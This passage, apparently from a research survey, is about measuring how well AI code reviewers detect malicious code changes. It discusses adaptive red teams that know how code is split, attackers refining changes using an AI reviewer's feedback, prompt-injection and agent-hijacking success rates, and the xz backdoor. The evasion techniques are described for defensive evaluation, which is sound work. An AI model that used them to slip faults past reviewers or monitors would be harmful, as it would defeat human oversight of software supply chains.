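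Real attackers may well know how the code will be divided. *OpenAnt*'s division rule, for example, is public. It makes one unit per function, adds the function's dependencies from other files, and drops functions that outsiders can't reach, which removes about 97% of the code in large repositories. Anyone with the source code could apply the rule and see what a reviewer would receive. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) restates the old computer security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its mechanism secret.

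### How much adaptation can matter

Much of the method comes from research on images altered to fool image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests without such attacks "of very limited utility".

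Adaptation makes a large difference in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. With adaptation, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, and by 11.5 points on another. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a larger jump. Red-teamers developed attacks for a 2024 model on some tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

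These figures show that a defence can look strong mainly because nobody has yet designed an attack for it, but they don't predict what would happen in code review.

### What a test has to state

A red-team result means little without a description of the red team. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, rates attacks on factors that include elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, equipment and the window of opportunity. For a test of splitting, four details about the red team matter most.

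The red team may know nothing about how the code will be divided, know the rule for dividing it, or have the tool and its exact settings. If the division involves random choices, the experimenter should also state whether the red team sees them before it places the fault. Whether the red team knows the reviewer's model and instructions matters too.

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), people tried to make the model GPT-5-Mini break its instructions. They succeeded in 1.5% of attempts but on 36% of tasks, because they averaged about 33 attempts per task. Attackers of code review may also get many tries, since Yang and colleagues point out that they can test an automated reviewer cheaply and repeatedly. A private test carries little risk for an attacker, while a rejected submission to a real project may get the attacker banned, so an experimenter should count private tests and real submissions separately.

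Reviewers' explanations can help attackers as well as honest programmers. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers succeeded in 6.3% of cases after one round of review and 20.8% after five. When attackers learned only the verdict, they succeeded in 11.9% of cases after five rounds.

The experimenter should freeze the set of faults before scoring begins, so that nobody can drop faults with unfavorable results. In CyberDual, an attacker's first usable submission counted even if its exploit didn't work, and all three reviewers then saw the same frozen attacks.

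Freezing has a drawback when an experimenter compares schemes. Suppose a red team builds one set of faults to defeat clusters and another to defeat slices, with these invented detection rates:

| Faults built to defeat | Reviewed in clusters | Reviewed in slices |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 30% | 65% |
| Slices | 70% | 35% |

An experimenter with only the first set would conclude that slices detect more than twice as many faults as clusters. But when attackers know the scheme, the detection rate is 30% with clusters and 35% with slices, so the real difference is small. Each scheme, and each later version of it, therefore needs its own red-team effort.

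The same caution applies to reusing a frozen set of faults on a different reviewer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) analyses more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. So a set built against a weak reviewer could make a strong one look safer than it is.

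### Average and worst-case detection

*Average detection* is the mean detection rate over all the places a fault could be. *Worst-case detection* is the rate for the place an attacker would choose. In the four-module example, they are 40% and 20%.

With several faults, the order of calculation matters. Suppose reviewers detect fault X 80% of the time in one placement and 20% in another, and the reverse holds for fault Y. Each placement averages 50%, so "the worst placement" also scores 50%. But an attacker can choose a different placement for each fault and face 20% every time. If *d*ᵢ(*a*) is the chance of detecting fault *i* in placement *a*, the right measure is

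worst-case detection = the mean over *i* of [the minimum over *a* of *d*ᵢ(*a*)]

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the equivalent for images, scoring each image by the best attack on it.

However, noise tends to make the lowest measured detection rate too low. Suppose reviewers detect a fault 60% of the time in each of five placements, and they review each placement once. The chance that they detect it all five times is 0.6⁵, or 8%, so in 92% of cases at least one placement will appear to have a detection rate of zero. To avoid this bias, the experimenter should pick the worst placement from one set of reviews and measure its detection rate with new reviews.

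Red teaming can also overestimate worst-case detection, because a red team finds only the worst placements it can think of. The red team's skill affects the result. In CyberDual's windows of commits, Sonnet 5 missed 24% of all working attacks, with a range of 14% to 37% depending on which model and coding tool had produced them.

Averages over different kinds of attack can also be misleading. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would be close to 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty, and an attacker free to choose would pick the easy ones.

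### Random and overlapping divisions

A project can make the division hard to predict by choosing it at random after the attacker has submitted the code. Four modules can be paired in three ways: AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC. If each is equally likely, any two modules have a one in three chance of being grouped together, and the attacker faces 40% detection wherever the fault lies. Randomisation therefore raises the worst case to 40% without changing the average. Equal chances are best because the attacker would otherwise use a pair that is grouped together less often.

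The project can also run all three pairings, so that the divisions overlap and every pair of modules gets one joint review. The fault escapes only if the joint review misses it and both of the others do too. If the reviews are independent, detection is

1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 87%

This costs three times as much, since reviewers read every module three times. It also produces about three times as many false alarms, although some will be duplicates. A fair comparison therefore spends the same amount on other schemes:

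| Reviews | Worst-case detection | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One known pairing | 20% | 1 |
| One random pairing | 40% | 1 |
| The known pairing, three times | 49% | 3 |
| Three random draws, repeats allowed | 78% | 3 |
| All three pairings | 87% | 3 |

Repetition alone raises detection from 20% to 49%. The further rise to 87% comes from making sure that one review contains both modules.

Randomisation is much less effective if the attacker can try again. With 40% detection, an attacker who can submit three new faults has a 94% chance of getting at least one past detection. The project would have to ban the attacker after the first detection, or examine all of that person's other work.

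Both methods also look better in the example than they would in a larger program, because it has only four modules. With 100 modules in random pairs, two given modules land together in one of every 99 draws on average, and worst-case detection is 20.6%, hardly better than when the red team knows the pairing. Covering every pair would take 99 complete reviews of the program. Larger random pieces, of 20 modules each, would raise the worst case to about 32% if reviewers did equally well with ten times as much code, which is doubtful. If a fault needs three modules, no scheme that uses pairs can put all three in the same piece.

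### Why independence is doubtful

The 87% figure holds only if a miss in one review doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. But the reviews may fail for the same reason. A model that doesn't account for a successful return without a packet, as in libgit2, may miss the danger in every pairing.

Suppose half of the faults are easy, and reviewers detect them 100% of the time with both modules and 40% with one. The other half are hard, and reviewers detect them 60% of the time with both modules and never with one. The averages are still 80% and 20%, but all three pairings together now detect 80% of the faults. This is the lowest possible figure with these averages, because the joint review alone detects 80%. Overlapping divisions are therefore fairly robust to shared blind spots. When the known pairing is repeated three times, detection falls more, from 49% to 39%. An attacker who knows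 which faults are hard would plant only those, and the three pairings would then detect 60%.

Language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same set of items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better reviewers may not be more independent.

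Code reviewers also tend to miss the same attacks. CyberDual includes 312 single-commit attacks whose authors had seen the project's own repair. All three reviewers missed the same 11, whereas about 0.3 would be expected if their misses were independent. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all the attacks but only 69% of those that Sonnet 5 missed. A model from a second developer is still useful, and a project that runs several pairings could give each pairing to a different model.

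### Attacks that survived an earlier review

Testing a new scheme only on faults that the old one missed biases the comparison in favor of the new scheme. Suppose two schemes each detect 60 of 100 faults, independently of each other. The old scheme misses 40, and the new one detects 24 of those. The detection rates on these 40 faults are 60% for the new scheme and 0% for the old one, even though the schemes are equally good.

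Gong and colleagues' default reviewer stopped 126 of 159 attacks, and they tested five improved reviewers on the other 33. The best one that did not receive the exploit caught 23. The default reviewer scores zero on this set because the set contains only attacks it missed, though a second run of it might have caught some. The 23 catches show that the new reviewer adds something as a second review, but not how well it would do as a replacement. If it missed 20 of the 126 attacks that the default reviewer stopped, it would catch 81% overall, against 79% for the default.

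*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) may have a milder version of this bias. Steinberg and Gal list a reviewer panel's verdict among the checks they used to select attacks, but they also state that reviewers' results did not affect the selection. When they told Sonnet 4.6 to review as a security tester, its miss rate fell from 21.6% to 3.0%. They call this result non-adaptive because they had curated the attacks against reviewers with ordinary instructions. An attacker who expected a security tester might evade it more often.

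The remedy is to score every valid fault under every scheme, including the faults that the first scheme caught.

### How far existing benchmarks go

None of the four benchmarks of malicious changes gives the attacker a division that hides code from the reviewer:

| Benchmark | Feedback from reviewers | What reviewers had |
|---|---|---|
| CyberDual | None | One commit or the whole window |
| PRWeaver | Used in 8 of 208 attacks | One pull request or several, plus the repository |
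| MOSAIC-Bench | None, as stated | The combined change, sometimes with the repository |
| Gong and colleagues | Up to five rounds | One pull request and its review history |

CyberDual's attackers knew what counted as a win but never saw the reviewer's prompt. In the maintenance windows, they were asked to spread the fault over at least two commits, but the reviewer received the whole window. PRWeaver comes closer to testing attackers who know how the code will be divided, because Wang and colleagues placed the parts of each attack in separate pull requests, though the reviewers could still search the repository. Few of the attacks had been adapted to a reviewer, so the small effect of the pull request boundaries may not hold against attackers who have studied the reviewer.

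No published test appears to have measured detection of faults inserted by a red team that knew the slicing or clustering scheme. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. The red team would receive the program, the splitting tool and its settings, and would submit a fixed number of faults, each with a PoC. A second red team would do the same with an equal budget but no knowledge of the scheme. Reviewers would then look for both sets of faults in the ordinary pieces, and again in oracle pieces that contain all the necessary code. The oracle pieces are needed because the informed team's faults might be harder to recognise however the code is divided. The test would show that knowing the scheme helped only if detection dropped more from oracle pieces to ordinary ones for the informed team's faults than for the other team's.

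## Real backdoors as a check on planted ones

Nearly all the planted faults described so far are in source code, because that is what experimenters divide and reviewers read. A real attacker can use any file that goes into the finished program. The best-documented example is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is on many Linux systems. The backdoor was in two releases in early 2024 and would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines through SSH, the usual remote login service, without logging in.

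### Where the parts of the xz backdoor were

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found most of the backdoor in two test data files in the project's Git repository. The rest was in a build script (instructions for compiling the program) that was only in the *release archives*, the packages of files that a project publishes with each version. Many Linux distributions build their own copies from these archives. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the attacker added the test data on 23 February 2024 and published the first archive with the script the next day.

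The backdoor needed both parts. The project's original maintainer, Lasse Collin, known online as Larhzu, explains in *xz backdoor* that the test files are harmless without the code that triggers them, which was never in Git. The different units of review would therefore have contained the following:

| Unit of review | Malicious test data | Malicious build script |
|---|---|---|
| One commit | Only in the commits that added or changed it | No |
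| One source file | No | No |
| A slice of the library code | No | No |
| The whole Git repository | Yes | No |
| The full release archive | Yes | Yes |
| Only what the archive adds to the repository | No | Yes |

In the co-location model, *c* is zero for this fault under every scheme that divides the repository, and it would still be zero if one reviewer read the whole repository at once. The library's own code gained a feature in June 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and a slice could have included it. But according to Cox's timeline, this change may have been an innocent optimisation, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

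The last row of the table leaves much less to read than the full archive, so it looks like a practical compromise. However, *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) points out that archives usually differ from their repositories by many generated files and copies of other projects' code, which are tedious for people to check. A reviewer would also have had only half of the fault, although that may be enough to raise a question.

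Reviewers checking the project commit by commit would have had to find very few bad commits among many good ones. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, collected 1,020 commits from the project's history, eight of them malicious. The attacker had been contributing for more than two years, and much of that work was documentation and translations.

### How people found it, and what they missed

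Freund, a database developer, found the xz backdoor while investigating two symptoms, not while reviewing xz. Logins on a test system were using too much processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks how a running program uses memory, was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library, up from the normal 0.3. Freund traced the symptoms to the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release. Przymus and Durieux call the discovery lucky, and Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, credits diligence and perhaps luck.

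By then Debian and Fedora had put the release into test versions of their systems, so for about a month anyone could have examined an archive that contained every part. There is no record that anyone recognised the backdoor by reading it. This is only weak evidence that it was hard to recognise, because nobody knows how many people looked.

A second act of sabotage from the same weeks shows more clearly that a reviewer can miss a fault even when all of it is in one piece. One commit contained the whole fault, a change to a build file that stopped the program from using Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. Git records Collin as the committer, and Cox's timeline suggests that he probably overlooked the problem.

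Collin later reviewed the attacker's commits, and Tukaani, the organisation behind xz, published the review notes in May 2024. The notes identify the sabotage and the commits that carried parts of the backdoor. According to the notes, Collin never reviewed the `.github` directory, which holds settings for the project's automated checks. Even a review prompted by an attack can leave out a whole kind of file.

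### Reviewing what the build produces

The compiled library contains the result of the build, wherever the build's inputs came from. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) compared compiled versions of successive releases. A model summarised each changed function and scored how sensitive the function's behaviour was. It then judged the whole update from the summaries of the five or ten highest-scoring functions.

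They first planted three kinds of malware in six open-source projects, each as a single C source file. Given five functions and the project's list of changes, GPT-5 mini flagged 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The 98% depends on an unusual sample in which three quarters of the updates were malicious. These figures imply false alarms on about 4% of clean updates. If one update in a thousand were malicious, the system would raise about 60 false alarms for every correct one.

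Udeshi and colleagues then compared the backdoored xz library with an earlier version. The versions differed in 79 functions, and the malicious ones were among the five highest-scoring with both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The system selected these five by score alone, so they weren't an oracle piece. GPT-5 classified the update as malicious. GPT-5 mini classified it as benign when given its own summaries but as malicious when given GPT-5's, so its miss came from its summaries rather than the selection of functions.

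This is one case, and the attack was famous by the time these models appeared, so their answers may draw on training data about it. Udeshi and colleagues also report no comparison between two clean versions of xz, which would have shown whether the models raise false alarms on that library.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a check that takes less work and doesn't involve reading code. Its tool, Foreman, takes a list of the files that each stage of a build may open, and warns when a stage opens any other file. Given a rule that compiling xz should not require its test data, Foreman flagged the two malicious files and no others. The researchers wrote this rule for a known attack, so the result doesn't show how many projects would already have had such a rule. But a project could reasonably adopt it without knowing about any attack.

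### One detector, two stages

In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) tested their backdoor detector, Lily, on both single commits and full releases. Lily runs the program before and after a change on inputs from a fuzzer, and records which types of request the program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input. Each run lasts ten minutes.

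The 13 backdoors came from a collection that Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues assembled in *ROSA* (2025). Three were real, one each from the programming language PHP and the file-transfer servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd. Researchers had written the other ten for the collection. For the new test, Kokkonis and colleagues planted each backdoor once as a commit and again in three or four releases of the same program, and ran Lily 20 times on every change.

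| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a backdoor | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that detected it | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Clean changes | 432 | 50 |
| Runs with a false alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Lily detected every backdoor at least once in both commits and releases, so testing the larger unit, the release, caught no backdoor that testing commits always missed. The lower detection rate for releases probably has little to do with their size. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute it to three programs whose older releases had only rudimentary fuzzing harnesses. Without those three, the detection rates are 95% for commits and 96% for releases.

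A project would normally run the check once per change, not 20 times, so a release check could still catch a backdoor that a single commit check had missed. If the runs are independent, the reported rates imply that one run at each stage would detect about 96% of these backdoors, and two runs on the commit would detect about 97%. For a backdoor that arrives in a commit, the release check therefore adds no more than a second run on the commit would.

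The false-alarm rates also need careful comparison, because a release combines many commits. At 0.2% per commit, checking about 22 commits separately produces as many false alarms on average as one release check. The PHP releases in the test differed by about two million lines, which suggests far more than 22 commits, so checking each commit might well interrupt the developers more often. The release rate is also very uncertain, because 40 of its 43 false alarms came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile that Lily flagged in every run.

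When Lily raises an alarm at either stage, it helps human reviewers by listing the changed lines that ran on the suspicious input or led to the unusual requests. For releases, these reports averaged 12 lines or fewer per program, and all of them pointed to code that revealed the backdoor. A tool can thus test a large unit of code and give a person only a very small part of it to review.

### What the test made equal

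Giving both stages the same backdoors is the right way to compare detection rates, but it hides the main difference between the stages. The attackers on ProFTPD and vsFTPd replaced the release packages on the projects' servers and never submitted a commit. Lily detected these two backdoors in 34 of 40 commit runs, but the real attacks had no commit to check. Only a check on the release could have caught them, and for ProFTPD that check succeeded in 34 of 80 runs. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would have prevented all three real attacks, but for ProFTPD a single ten-minute run might easily have failed.

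Of the four real attacks discussed here, only the one on PHP was entirely in the repository. The experiment leaves out the xz backdoor because triggering it requires the attacker's private key, so a fuzzer has practically no chance of triggering it. Excluding it was sensible for a test of fuzzing, but it means that the collection contains only backdoors suited to fuzzing.

Within that limit, the planted backdoors were about as hard to find as the real ones. With its standard starting inputs, the earlier detector in *ROSA* succeeded in 94 of 100 runs on planted backdoors and 55 of 70 on real ones. Of the 15 failures on real backdoors, 10 involved one Belkin router program. This is more encouraging than the gap Bundt and colleagues found between planted and accidental bugs in fuzzing, but it concerns how easily a program can trigger a backdoor and doesn't show whether a reader would find real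 and planted ones equally hard to recognise.

### Why incidents can't give a detection rate

A single incident can prove that a way of dividing code leaves something out. The xz backdoor proves this for any scheme that covers only source files, however many tests on source code the scheme passes.

Known incidents can't show how often reviewers detect backdoors, because the total number of backdoors is unknown. If the four attacks above were the only ones against comparable projects, people eventually found 100% of them, but if another 36 remain unnoticed, people have found 10%.

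The known cases are also a biased sample, because a backdoor normally becomes a public incident only if it gets past the project's checks and is later discovered. A maintainer who rejects a malicious change may take it for ordinary bad code and never report it, so public incidents make review look worse than it is. The sample also leaves out backdoors that nobody has noticed. Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing a half-second delay, and a backdoor without that delay might still be in use.

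Three of the four attacks depended on something outside the repository, but for the same reasons, this doesn't show that 75% of all backdoors do. Attacks that tamper with a release may be more likely to be discovered, because anyone can find the difference by comparing the archive with the repository.

### What to add to a collection of planted faults

Collections with faults planted only in source code measure detection in the files that reviewers receive. For example, the attacks by Yang and colleagues are all memory errors, although their paper opens with the xz case. Their results may be accurate for memory errors, but they can't show what splitting the code leaves out.

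Paired comparisons don't solve this problem. If slices and whole source files both omit build scripts, reviewers will miss a fault in a build script under both schemes, and testing more such faults would add no evidence that either scheme hides anything. The comparison needs a third condition in which reviewers receive the complete release, including any files in the release archive that aren't in the repository.

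Much of the checking requires no reviewers. An experimenter can list every file that the project uses to build, test and publish the program, run the splitting tool, and see which files appear in no piece. The results should list those files separately, with a detection rate of zero unless some other check covers them. Averaging them into an overall rate would require knowing how often attackers use such files, and we can't estimate that from the incidents.

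Adding the missing files to the pieces would help with build scripts, which people and models can read, but much less with binary test data. Collin's notes allow for new test files that come with the program that generates them, which would give reviewers something readable. Another option is to compare independent builds. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes rebuilding a suspect package from separately obtained source archives and checking that the results are bit-for-bit identical. An experiment that plants faults in test data or release archives should include such checks alongside the reviewers and count separately what each catches.
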